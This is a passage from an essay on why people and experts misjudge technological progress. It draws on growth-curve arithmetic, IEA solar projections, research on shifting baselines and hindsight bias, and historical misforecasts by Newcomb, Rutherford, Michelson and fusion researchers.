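By year 3 the straight line already looks doubtful, but the exponential and the S-curve are much harder to tell apart. In year 2 they differ by 3 per cent, which is less than the measurement error for most quantities of interest, yet by year 10 the exponential is eleven times the S-curve. In principle the S-curve can be identified early because its percentage growth keeps falling, from 98 per cent in the first year to 96 in the second and 93 in the third, but a single bad year would have the same effect.

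A different ceiling also changes later values greatly while barely affecting early ones. With a ceiling of 1,000 instead of 100, the value in year 2 is 3.99 instead of 3.88, but the value in year 10 is about 506. The early numbers contain almost no information about the ceiling, so a forecaster has to get it from somewhere else. Sometimes that is easy, as with the share of British homes with electric wiring, which could never pass 100 per cent. Nobody knows of a similar limit on what AI systems will be able to do, and assuming that one exists doesn't help a forecaster judge whether it is near enough to matter.

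The opposite of exponential growth bias is extending a curve past its ceiling. If growth follows the S-curve with a ceiling of 100, steady doubling is the better forecast through year 8, when it is about 3.5 times too high and the straight line is 4.5 times too low. From year 9, the straight line is closer. The rising travel speeds that Toffler cited are a real example of a curve with a ceiling.

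Because real growth usually slows down, the habit of underestimating exponential growth sometimes gives the right answer outside the laboratory by luck. Schonger and Sele note that most or all of the growth people care about runs into some limit, so an S-curve may be the better long-run model. I think the low answers in the experiments more likely come from this habit than from a sensible allowance for limits. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that nothing would interfere. The interest in Levy and Tasoff's questions compounded by definition, yet a third of their participants still answered as if it didn't.

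None of these experiments were about AI, and people seldom see AI progress as a neat series of numbers. The experiments are therefore a reason to expect people to underestimate it, but they can't show by how much.

### Official projections of solar power

Experts with computer models can also project growth as a straight line. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year with projections for the following decades. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar panels, and the main projection in that year's edition had the total growing about tenfold by 2030. That meant adding an average of about ten gigawatts a year, when the world was already adding seven or eight. By the end of 2016 the total was about 300 gigawatts, well above the projection for 2030.

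Later editions repeated the mistake. Year after year, the agency's main projection started from the new, higher level of annual installations and had them stay roughly flat or rise slowly from there. In a well-known chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra, actual installations climb steeply while one projection after another branches off almost horizontally. When the same amount is added every year, the total grows in a straight line, just as in the experiments.

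The cause was different, because the agency's staff were not guessing. Their main scenario included only policies governments had already adopted or announced. Many solar subsidies had an end date, so growth in the model tended to stop when the subsidies ended. The modellers also expected panel prices to fall more slowly than they did. The two errors reinforced each other, because cheaper panels sold better, and as sales grew, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply.

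The agency would also have been wrong to project steady doubling. Between 2009 and 2016, the world's solar capacity doubled about every 1.9 years. Had that continued, the total would have been almost 2,700 gigawatts by the end of 2022, but it was a little over 1,000. Adding 75 gigawatts a year, the amount installed in 2016, would have given 750, which is too low but much closer. Solar growth was still exponential in the loose sense that each year's additions tended to be larger than the last, but the doubling time had grown to more than three years.

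The agency replies to its critics that its scenarios show what would happen if governments did no more than they had already promised, and are not predictions. A government that dislikes the result can change its policy. This defence is fair, though limited. A projection of the form "if A, then B" is not refuted when A turns out to be false, and here A was false because governments did adopt new policies.

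But it doesn't excuse the assumption that costs would fall slowly, which was about technology as well as policy. It also doesn't help the many companies and ministries that used the main scenario to judge what would happen. They could have noticed that the solar projections had been too low for years and adjusted the next one upward. The same adjustment would have been wrong for green hydrogen and carbon capture, where official hopes turned out too high. The agency also publishes five-year forecasts of renewable power, which it does present as what it expects, and it has repeatedly had to raise those too, including by almost 30 per cent in 2022.

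## Forgetting how recently things were different

The energy agency's modellers had the figures for every earlier year, but most people judge how fast things are changing from memory, which is a poor record of what used to be normal.

### A sense of normal that moves

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that this happens to experts too. Scientists who study fish stocks take the stocks they found at the start of their careers as the natural level and measure later losses from there. The next generation starts with fewer fish and takes that smaller number as its standard, so each generation sees only its own part of the decline. Pauly told of a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark, where the tuna later almost disappeared.

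Pauly's term for the problem, *shifting baseline*, is still used. It refers to a sense of what is normal that changes as people get used to new conditions or as a new generation grows up. Macaulay had noticed much the same thing when he wrote that people assume the conditions they grew up with are necessary. Pauly's one-page essay included no measurements, and it left open how fast the baseline moves.

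People's sense of what weather is normal shifts within a few years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used 2.18 billion messages posted on Twitter in the United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared the number of messages about weather in each county and week with how far the temperature was from that county's average for the same week in the 1980s. People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual, but in places where the same unusual cold had returned for more than five years in a row, they no longer remarked on it. They seemed to be comparing the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years back.

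People still minded extreme temperatures, and wrote more gloomily about other subjects during them, even after five to ten years of exposure. Moore and colleagues then applied the moving baseline to a high-emissions climate projection. The country warms greatly over the century, but a typical year is only slightly warmer than people would by then expect, and 26 per cent of years are cooler than expected.

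The study compares counties with different histories rather than following the same people over time. Its results for heat are also less precise than those for cold. People who no longer post about a mild winter may still remember that winters used to be colder.

Moore and colleagues studied how people judge weather, but the same arithmetic applies to technology. If a quantity grows by 7 per cent a year and people compare it with what they knew four years earlier, it will always look about 31 per cent above normal. Compared with twenty years earlier, it would have almost quadrupled. If people judge technology against a baseline as recent as the one they use for weather, steady exponential progress would feel like modest improvement that never speeds up. That assumption is a guess, because old films and photographs remind people of old technology, while few things remind them of ordinary weather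 in the past.

### What people stop talking about

Older people could correct the young if they kept describing how things used to be, but people move on to other topics. Attention to scientific papers, patents, songs, films and athletes falls steeply for some years and then declines much more slowly. "The universal decay of collective memory and attention" fitted this curve to data including 485,105 physics papers and about 1.7 million American patents, and explained it by two kinds of memory. *Communicative memory* is sustained by conversation and fades quickly, while *cultural memory* is kept in records such as books and databases and fades slowly.

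In their model, conversation dies away at a rate *p* and feeds new records at a rate *r*, while attention to the records fades at a rate *q*. If attention starts at 1, then after *t* years it is

[(*p* − *q*)e^(−(*p* + *r*)*t*) + *r*e^(−*qt*)] / (*p* + *r* − *q*).

The first term is large at the start but soon vanishes, leaving the second. With illustrative rates of 0.25 for *p*, 0.10 for *r* and 0.005 for *q*, attention falls to 41 per cent of its initial level after five years and 30 per cent after ten, but is still 26 per cent after twenty. Records replaced conversation as the main source of attention after about five or six years for songs and twenty to thirty for athletes.

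Papers and patents are products of scientific and technical progress, so this evidence is a little more relevant than tweets about the weather. But a paper can lose citations because better work has replaced it, in which case faster progress would itself make attention fade faster. For songs, films and athletes, the researchers compared old and new ones at a single moment instead of following each one over time. The curve is good evidence that people soon stop mentioning something, but it doesn't show whether they have forgotten what life was like before it.

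### Predicting one's own change

People seem to predict less change in themselves than their experience would suggest. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, nearly all of them reached through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the largest study, 7,519 people completed a standard personality questionnaire. They then completed it again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years' time, with the choice made at random. The study compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so that 30-year-olds and 40-year-olds, for example, described the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. Further studies found the same for values and for favourites such as food,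 music and hobbies.

The older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this against a survey that had tested 3,808 Americans twice, about a decade apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the two real tests agreed at 0.52. In the researchers' own survey, people's present and remembered personalities agreed at 0.51, and their present and predicted personalities at 0.65. So memory looked accurate and prediction too cautious. But the check is weaker than it seems. As Jarrett (2013) pointed out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, the two surveys used different questionnaires. The real tests were also years apart, so part of the difference between them came from chance variation in how people answered on the day, while people gave their present and predicted ratings in one sitting.

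The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg's more basic objection, reported by the journalist David Berreby, was that failing to predict a specific change is different from expecting no change. Suppose each of a person's five favourites has a 30 per cent chance of changing within ten years. The best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so answering "the same" five times is not a mistake, even though the chance that at least one will change is 83 per cent.

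Participants in the 2013 paper rated their favourites on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the main analysis reduced to "same" or "different". On the full scale, where people could express doubt, the gap between memory and prediction was still statistically significant but much smaller, with a coefficient of 0.06 instead of 0.19. But the gap also appeared when 1,163 people answered a general question about how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and Ellenberg's objection doesn't apply to that question.

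In the most quoted result, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago within the next week. Jarrett thought the comparison unfair, since the people looking back might have disliked the band's later albums or already seen it several times.

A proper test compares people's predictions about their future with what later happens. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) did this using data from 2,390 Americans who rated their lives from 0 to 10 in three surveys about nine years apart. In the second survey, they also predicted their rating ten years later. Only 36 per cent predicted too little change, while 38 per cent were accurate and 26 per cent predicted too much. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach,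 Gilbert and Wilson) reached the opposite conclusion from the same data.

Both sides' calculations were correct. In their reply, *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) calculated that people predicted their life satisfaction would change by an average of 0.82 points, up or down, but it changed by 0.97. So people underestimated change on average even though most individuals did not. Ignoring the direction of change also hides that many younger people expected too much improvement. Among those aged 30 to 49, 56 per cent ended up less satisfied than they had predicted.

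This evidence is weak support for any claim about technology. Even if people do underestimate how much their own tastes will change, they may judge the future of medicine or computing differently. Jarrett asked in 2013 whether the bias extended to predictions about human culture in general, but none of these studies tested that.

### After the surprise

A forecaster who was badly wrong can learn from the mistake only by noticing it. *Hindsight bias*, the tendency to think after an event that it was more predictable than it really was, can make the mistake harder to notice.

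*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiment. Participants read about an unfamiliar historical event. One account, described in LessWrong's *Hindsight bias*, covered fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and had four possible endings. One group read only the background. Four other groups each heard that a different ending was true, so at least three of them heard something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending would have seemed beforehand. People gave a higher probability to whichever ending they had heard, true or not. They also changed their minds about which facts in the account were relevant.

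The effect is moderate. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which people rated the actual outcome about 61 per cent likely in hindsight and 50 per cent in foresight. People who had first judged in hindsight could also correct themselves when instructed to judge in foresight. Their average rating fell from 59 to 49 per cent, although they still knew what had happened.

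Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. The version closest to scientific progress has replicated better. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff described scientific experiments to people and asked how likely the first result was to hold up. Those who were told the result had happened were more confident in it than those who only imagined it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication with 608 people and a small to medium effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

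For forecasters, the most harmful kind of forgetting is probably misremembering their own forecasts. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their expectations as closer to what happened than they had been. Yet the same people rated the outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable afterwards, so a person can feel surprised and still misremember the forecast.

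If one forecaster gives an event a 10 per cent chance, another gives it 50 per cent, and it happens, the evidence favours the second forecaster by five to one. If the first remembers having said 40 per cent, the evidence seems to favour the second by only five to four, and there is hardly anything to learn from it. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that, in the extreme, seeing no surprises in the past could lead to many surprises in the future.

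This mechanism doesn't depend on the subject of the forecast, so we can apply it to technology more safely than the findings about weather or personality. It is also a good reason to judge forecasters by what they wrote down beforehand rather than by what they now remember expecting.

### AI milestones once machines reach them

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether a chess program would ever be able to beat anyone. He guessed not, because he thought a program that good would have to be generally intelligent and might get bored with chess. In February 1996, IBM's Deep Blue won a single game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a full match the next year.

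Computers took longer to win at Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the same newspaper that it might be a hundred years, or even longer, before a computer beat humans at the game. Nineteen years later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Within days the roboticist Jean-Christophe Baillie published an article called *Why AlphaGo Is Not AI*.

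The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked about this pattern, saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. But some of the discounting is reasonable. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. People who had believed that only a general intelligence could beat Kasparov learned they were wrong, and Hofstadter said so openly.

Computers' success at chess may be weak evidence of how close machines are to thinking, but Hut's estimate of a hundred years for Go is still evidence of how well an intelligent observer could judge the pace of progress. Someone who decides in hindsight that Go was always easy for computers has no reason to doubt the next forecast of a hundred years.

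These cases can't show how common the habit is, because they are famous for their failed forecasts. Only Hofstadter is on record both before and after his forecast failed. Hut and Baillie are different people, and Baillie may never have thought Go was a good test of intelligence. Some people also expected progress to be faster than it was. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

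### Would people in 1945 have believed it?

If people judge what is possible by what they have recently lived through, those who have seen more upheaval should find it easier to imagine great change. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has suggested something like this. He thinks people between about 1900 and the 1970s took the prospect of a radically different future, wonderful or terrible, much more seriously than educated Americans do now. After 1918 they talked in earnest about abolishing war, and Keynes and Bertrand Russell wrote about a world in which people would hardly need to work.

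Someone who was fifty in 1945 had lived through two world wars, the collapse of centuries-old empires, the rise of communism, and the spread of cars and radio. Shlegeris thinks no fifty-year-old American today has lived through anything comparable. Phones, the internet and AI have changed daily life a great deal, but in ways that are easier to overlook. He therefore suspects people in 1945 would have been more willing to believe in *transformative AI*, AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

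Shlegeris has little evidence for this appealing idea. Keynes and Russell were no more typical of their time than AI researchers are of ours, and he has no survey of what ordinary people expected in 1945. Fifty-year-old Americans today have also seen the Soviet Union fall, the internet arrive and a pandemic close schools around the world. Some of the change since 1945 is hard to see. Nobody had sequenced a complete human genome before this century, but doing so changed far fewer people's daily routines than the washing machine did. Macaulay's contemporaries also fit the idea poorly. A fifty-year-old in 1830 had lived through the French Revolution, Napoleon and the first steam railways, yet Macaulay still complained that nobody expected any improvement.

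Even if Shlegeris is right about what people in 1945 would have believed, that doesn't make them better forecasters. Many of their grand hopes failed, and some of the political ones ended in catastrophe. Later generations may have grown cautious because they remembered this.

### Showing before and after

Gradual change can be easier to notice when it is shown as two states instead of a slope. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell et al., 2025) tested this with an invented town where people skate on the lake in winter. Some participants saw a chart of the average winter temperature for each year from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a chart of whether the lake froze each year. The two charts had equally strong trends. On a scale from 1 to 10, the 387 people who saw the lake chart gave the effect of climate change on the town an average rating of 7.5,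 compared with 6.6 among the 379 who saw temperatures. The lake group also perceived a larger change in temperature than the temperature group did. A test with records from five real lakes gave similar averages of 7.8 and 6.7.

The lake chart works partly by misleading people. In another experiment, the change was steady in both charts, but 73 per cent of those who saw the lake chart thought there had been a sudden shift, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw the temperature chart. Liu and colleagues found that a statistical model built to detect shifts makes the same mistake. Temperatures vary from year to year, so the model can treat a small rise as noise. But a lake either freezes or it doesn't, and when frozen years become less frequent, the simplest explanation is that something changed at a particular moment.

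They recommend showing both charts together, which seems right for technology too. A chart showing only whether most British homes had electric wiring would switch from "no" to "yes" in a single year, and hide the half-century during which wiring spread from a few rich men's houses. People in the experiments saw more change, but that is an improvement only if they had been seeing too little. It is unclear whether 7.5 is a better answer than 6.6, because "how much has the town been affected" has no correct answer.

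Participants spent about two minutes on the task, and Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts or whether people would get used to a lake that no longer freezes. Computers' victories at chess and Go give some reason to think they would, because both were clear before-and-after changes and people soon stopped finding them remarkable. It might help to print the old forecast beside the date of the event, so that readers see Hut's forecast of a hundred years for Go next to the nineteen it took.

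## Why scientists misjudged what was possible

Some of the worst underestimates came from well-informed people who had done calculations. In 1926, Professor A. W. Bickerton argued that nobody could shoot a projectile to the Moon. It would need about 15,180 calories per gram to escape the Earth, and nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew of, supplies less than 1,500. Since the explosive didn't have enough energy to lift even its own weight out of Earth's gravity, he called the idea "basically impossible".

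His figures were about right, but fuel doesn't have to escape the Earth. A rocket burns it on the way up and leaves it behind, so the shortage of energy only means the rocket must start out many times heavier than its cargo. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Robert Goddard had explained this years earlier.

Bickerton found that the method he knew was inadequate and concluded that no method would work. That conclusion follows only if he had considered every possible method. Experts probably draw such conclusions so easily because they know the existing methods better than anyone else.

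### Clarke's two failures

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, an early campaigner for space flight, used Bickerton as an example in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). Clarke thought wrong claims of impossibility had two sources. The first is a *failure of nerve*, in which the forecaster has all the relevant facts but can't accept what they imply. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints the chapter that describes it.

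The second, from the chapter in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), is a *failure of imagination*. The forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts, but a vital fact is still undiscovered and the forecaster doesn't admit that it might exist. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never learn what the stars are made of, because nobody could bring back a sample and he knew of no other way to find out. A few decades later astronomers were using the spectroscope to identify the chemistry of stars from their light. Clarke thought no one in Comte's day could have imagined this.

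The two failures need different remedies. Bickerton could have avoided his mistake by reading Goddard. No existing work would have corrected Comte, so he could only have left some probability for future discoveries.

### Newcomb on flying machines

Simon Newcomb, the most famous American astronomer of his time, is Clarke's main example of a failure of nerve. Newcomb's 1901 magazine article *Is the Airship Coming?* argues that the larger a flying machine is, the harder it is to keep in the air, because doubling every dimension makes it eight times as heavy but gives its wings only four times the area. Newcomb concluded that the first machine to fly would be the smallest, made by a watchmaker and able to carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought that carrying a man would require a new metal, very light and very stiff, or a new force.

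Newcomb added more objections in an essay that he later included in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He argued that a flying machine, unlike a bird with its own brain, must carry a pilot, who adds 150 pounds of dead weight. He also argued that the machine would drop as soon as the pilot slowed down to land, because only speed kept it up. He claimed that, historically, people had almost never solved a problem that defeated their predecessors without first discovering something those predecessors had no idea of. He thought the case against flight with known materials and forces was "as complete as it is possible for the demonstration of any physical fact".

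The geometry is correct, but it applies only to machines of the same design flying at the same speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a machine twice the size can support itself by flying 41 per cent faster. It then needs about 41 per cent more power for each pound of weight, which is a real difficulty, but a better engine can overcome it. Newcomb wrote only of steam and electricity, although petrol engines were already driving cars. The Wright brothers didn't need his stiff metal, because they braced two cloth-covered wings against each other with struts and wires, much like a bridge. As for landing, Otto Lilienthal had landed gliders many times in the 1890s, before he died in a glider crash.

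Newcomb knew his argument had a gap. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that an inventor could avoid the scaling law by changing the design instead of enlarging it, and Newcomb agreed that this was "quite true".

The essay first appeared on 22 October 1903, according to Today in Science History, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. In that version Newcomb thought it "quite likely" that the new century would see natural forces that could carry people between continents faster than a bird. In the book, published more than two years after the flight, he called this only "not impossible". By 1911 an aviator named Atwood had flown from St Louis to New York in a machine that needed no new forces or materials. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* raised the question of what Newcomb, who had died two years earlier, would have thought of it.

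Clarke's label doesn't fit Newcomb very well, because it implies that he knew the facts but lacked the courage to accept them. Clarke himself wrote that Newcomb did not understand aerodynamics. It is simpler to say that Newcomb was an expert in one science judging another. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had built gliders, knew the field and was more hopeful. In The Popular Science Monthly (1904), he saw "dawnings of two possible solutions" to the problem of flight, in balloons and in flying machines. Wise found that expertise in a field made no difference to accuracy, so this case is weak grounds for a general rule, though Chanute would have been worth asking in 1903.

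### Rutherford, Szilard and the energy of the atom

Ernest Rutherford was speaking within his own field when he dismissed atomic power. He had discovered the atomic nucleus, and in 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Newspapers promised boundless energy. But in September 1933 Rutherford told a meeting of the British Association that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine", according to the Times report reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011).

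Rutherford's exact words are uncertain, and the versions differ on whether he was making a forecast. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a version limited to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge, which makes it a statement about 1933. In another version, from a 1939 biography, he believed that people were "not likely ever" to get useful amounts of energy this way.

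The statement was right about 1933. Splitting a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts (the unit physicists use for the energy of single particles). But Rutherford explained in a 1936 lecture that only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus. If each proton carried one million electronvolts, the experimenters had to put in about six million times as much energy as they got out.

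Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about the speech in London. It irritated him, and he kept thinking about it as he walked. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he saw a way round the problem while waiting at a traffic light. If a neutron could split a nucleus of some element, and each split released two more neutrons, those two could split two more nuclei, then four, then eight. If no neutrons escaped, 80 doublings would split about 10²⁴ nuclei, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford had counted the energy spent on every shot, but a chain reaction needs only one shot to start it.

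The traffic-light story may be tidier than what happened, since Szilard told it in two versions, according to BBC's *A Point of View*. He certainly applied for a patent on the chain reaction in the spring of 1934, but he didn't know which element would work. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He wanted to test all 92 elements in turn, but couldn't interest other physicists. One of them, Patrick Blackett, told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England.

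Then in December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The barium had formed when uranium nuclei split in two. Four years later, on 2 December 1942, Szilard's idea worked the first time anyone tried it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*.

Clarke counted Rutherford's mistake as a failure of imagination, because the vital fact, fission, was still undiscovered. But Clarke's definition also requires the forecaster to rule out such a discovery, and Rutherford didn't. In the 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could find a way to produce them with little energy. Around 1930 he had told a senior defence official that work on the nucleus might one day matter to the country.

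The historian John Jenkin goes further and argues that Rutherford played down atomic energy on purpose, to delay a terrible weapon. The conversation with the official fits this theory, but the 1936 lecture is hard to reconcile with it, because Rutherford would probably not have recommended neutrons to an audience if he were trying to hide their danger.

Other leading physicists were at least as doubtful. A headline in December 1934 had Einstein calling the effort fruitless, and in 1936 Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal seemed. Their misjudgment was partly a failure of nerve after all, or at least of attention. Badash and colleagues note that the masses of the elements were known well enough to show that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy, yet nobody seems to have considered it.

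Lev Landau, a Russian theorist in his twenties, made the best forecast of the period. He accepted Rutherford's arithmetic but also identified the discovery that would make it irrelevant. When asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was a fantasy, he said that it seemed to be with charged particles, but that if somebody found a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons, "one is all set".

### Michelson and the sixth decimal place

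Albert Michelson is famous for supposedly announcing, in a July 1894 speech at the University of Chicago, that physics was finished. He began the speech, *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, by saying it was "never safe to affirm" that physics had no more marvels in store, a sentence that people who repeat the story usually leave out. He then said that most of the grand underlying principles had probably been established, and quoted an unnamed eminent physicist who expected future truths to come from "the sixth place of decimals".

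Michelson, who built some of the most precise instruments of his day, was explaining why precision mattered. He was predicting where discoveries would come from, not that they would end. In 1903 he argued more fully that measurements pushed to the limit reveal small exceptions to accepted laws, and that these exceptions lead to discoveries. Astronomers had found Neptune because Uranus strayed slightly from its predicted path, and Lord Rayleigh had discovered argon because nitrogen taken from the air weighed slightly more than expected.

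That prediction was about half right. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895 by noticing a screen glowing when it shouldn't have, not by measuring to more decimal places. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity the next year from a darkened photographic plate. Michelson reused his 1894 lines in a speech in Kansas, and Today in Science History's *A.A. Michelson Quotes* dates a printed version to 1 January 1896, within days of Röntgen's first report.

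But precise measurement also led to bigger changes than Michelson expected. Mercury's orbit turns 43 seconds of arc more per century than Newton's theory predicts. That is about eight parts in a hundred million of the angle the planet travels in that time, too small to show even in the sixth decimal place. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Michelson's clearest mistake was to think, in 1903, that such exceptions would almost surely add to the old laws without overthrowing them. By then, physicists had known about X-rays and radioactivity for seven years.

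Most of the facts behind relativity and radioactivity were undiscovered in 1894, which suggests that Michelson's mistake was a failure of imagination. But he had explicitly allowed for marvels, and he already knew one of the vital facts. In 1887 he and Edward Morley had looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found no sign of it, but neither man concluded that there was no ether. On that point his mistake looks more like one of Clarke's failures of nerve, though Einstein didn't show what physics would look like without the ether until eighteen years after the experiment. Millikan (1938), in *Biographical Memoir of Albert Abraham Michelson*, remembered hearing the Chicago speech and wrote that Michelson later "upbraided himself unmercifully" for using the line about decimals.

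### What a committee missed in 1937

Asking many experts is one remedy for the blind spots of a single expert. In 1937 the United States government published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a long survey of inventions likely to affect American life over the next ten to twenty-five years. A committee under the sociologist William Ogburn produced it, with specialists writing on fields such as farming, transport, communications and power. The specialists mostly looked for existing inventions and asked what would happen as these spread. The report argued that this approach gave society time to prepare, because an invention usually takes many years to go from first development to wide use.

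The report picked out thirteen inventions as especially important, including television, plastics, air conditioning, synthetic rubber, the mechanical cotton picker and facsimile transmission. Most of them spread, though the fax machine took about half a century. Prefabricated houses, petrol made from coal and crops grown in trays of liquid mattered much less than the committee hoped. This record is respectable, and far better than that of Schnaars's business forecasts. But the report missed five of the most important developments of the next ten years.

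| Development | What existed in mid-1937 | What happened by 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | British and American engineers had detected aircraft by radio, in secret | Britain used it against German bombers in 1940 |
| Jet aircraft | Frank Whittle had run his first jet engine that April | Jet fighters entered service in 1944 |
| Antibiotics | Alexander Fleming had published his discovery of penicillin in 1929 | Factories were mass-producing penicillin by 1944 |
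| Electronic computers | Alan Turing had described a general computing machine on paper | The first large electronic machines were running by 1945 |
| Nuclear energy | Nobody had discovered fission | A reactor ran in 1942 and two bombs destroyed cities in 1945 |

Only nuclear energy depended on a basic fact that nobody knew. The other four had already begun, so in Clarke's terms missing them looks like a failure of nerve. That judgment seems harsh, because the committee could not have known about secret radar trials, and in 1937 Fleming's mould, which he had struggled to purify, was one of many laboratory curiosities. A survey of visible inventions misses those that are still secret or don't yet look important. The war also shortened the usual delays, because governments paid for development on a scale that no company would have risked, and a committee could hardly have predicted when that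 would happen.

### In defence of the doubters

Clarke based his best-known law on these stories: when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, "he is very probably wrong". The stories can't support the law because, like any list of famous bad predictions, they leave out the cases where the doubters were right.

Newcomb and other scientists were right in one such case, though hardly anyone remembers them for it. Congress paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Newcomb compared this to making a high tide in New York Harbor by blowing up the water. People ridiculed the scientists who called the attempt absurd.

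Rutherford's doubts also look more reasonable beside the promises he had been hearing for thirty years. In 1900 a chemist wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles. A few years later the press reported that an ounce of radium held enough energy to drive a car round the world. Nothing came of either idea, and in 1933 there was no better evidence for atomic power stations. *Three axioms proposed by British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke* quotes Isaac Asimov's proposed exception to Clarke's law, which is that if the public passionately supports an idea that elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right after all. This rule would have given the right answer about rainmaking, but in 1933 it would have wrongly favoured Rutherford.

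Newcomb compared flight to squaring the circle, which mathematicians had tried to do for thousands of years. They gave up because they had a proof that no construction with ruler and compass could work, including constructions nobody had thought of. Newcomb had no such proof for flight, only a list of failed attempts and known materials. Such a list is much weaker evidence than a proof, whether the question is flight or the odds that AI will solve a famous mathematical problem.

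Doubters can also be right most of the time and still make bad decisions. If an idea has a 2 per cent chance of working, it is worth testing if success would be worth more than fifty times the cost of the test. Blackett had good reason to think Szilard's scheme would fail, and he was right about beryllium. But checking 92 elements would have cost very little compared with what was at stake.

### Fusion, always too early

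Controlled fusion shows that siding with the enthusiasts can lead a forecaster far wrong. Fusion joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, and it powers the Sun. In 1922 the chemist Francis Aston calculated that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. By 1952 American scientists had exploded a hydrogen bomb, which proved that people could release this energy.

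In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 British scientists announced promising results from a machine called ZETA. Their director, John Cockcroft, who had split lithium in Rutherford's laboratory, said he was 90 per cent certain that the neutrons they had detected came from fusion at very high temperature, but within months his team found that they didn't. In 1980 an American law set the goal of a demonstration power plant by the end of the century, but nobody built one.

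In December 2022, an American laboratory finally produced a fusion reaction that released more energy (3.15 megajoules) than its lasers had delivered to the fuel (2.05 megajoules). The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, and a power station would have to repeat the shot several times a second.

Comte and Rutherford were wrong because a fact they didn't know about would make the task easier. The fusion forecasters were wrong because hot gas kept escaping from magnetic fields in ways that theorists had not predicted. They may also have expected fusion to progress as quickly as fission, which had taken only four years to go from discovery to a working reactor. Since undiscovered facts can speed up progress or slow it down, allowing for surprises should widen the range of dates in a forecast rather than make every date earlier.

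Supporters of fusion often blame its delay on a lack of money. An American plan of 1976 gave earlier dates for larger budgets, and governments then spent less than the ambitious versions required. This may well explain part of the delay. Clarke could have given the same explanation, since he claimed that people will achieve anything theoretically possible "if it is desired greatly enough". He gave no date, and no way to measure desire except by whether the thing gets done, so no failure could count against the claim. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly warned that nobody can refute forecasts of unlimited future technology. The warning is sound, although his own example, that AI was stuck on reasoning and common sense after fifty years, has aged badly.

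## How existing schools hid what people could learn

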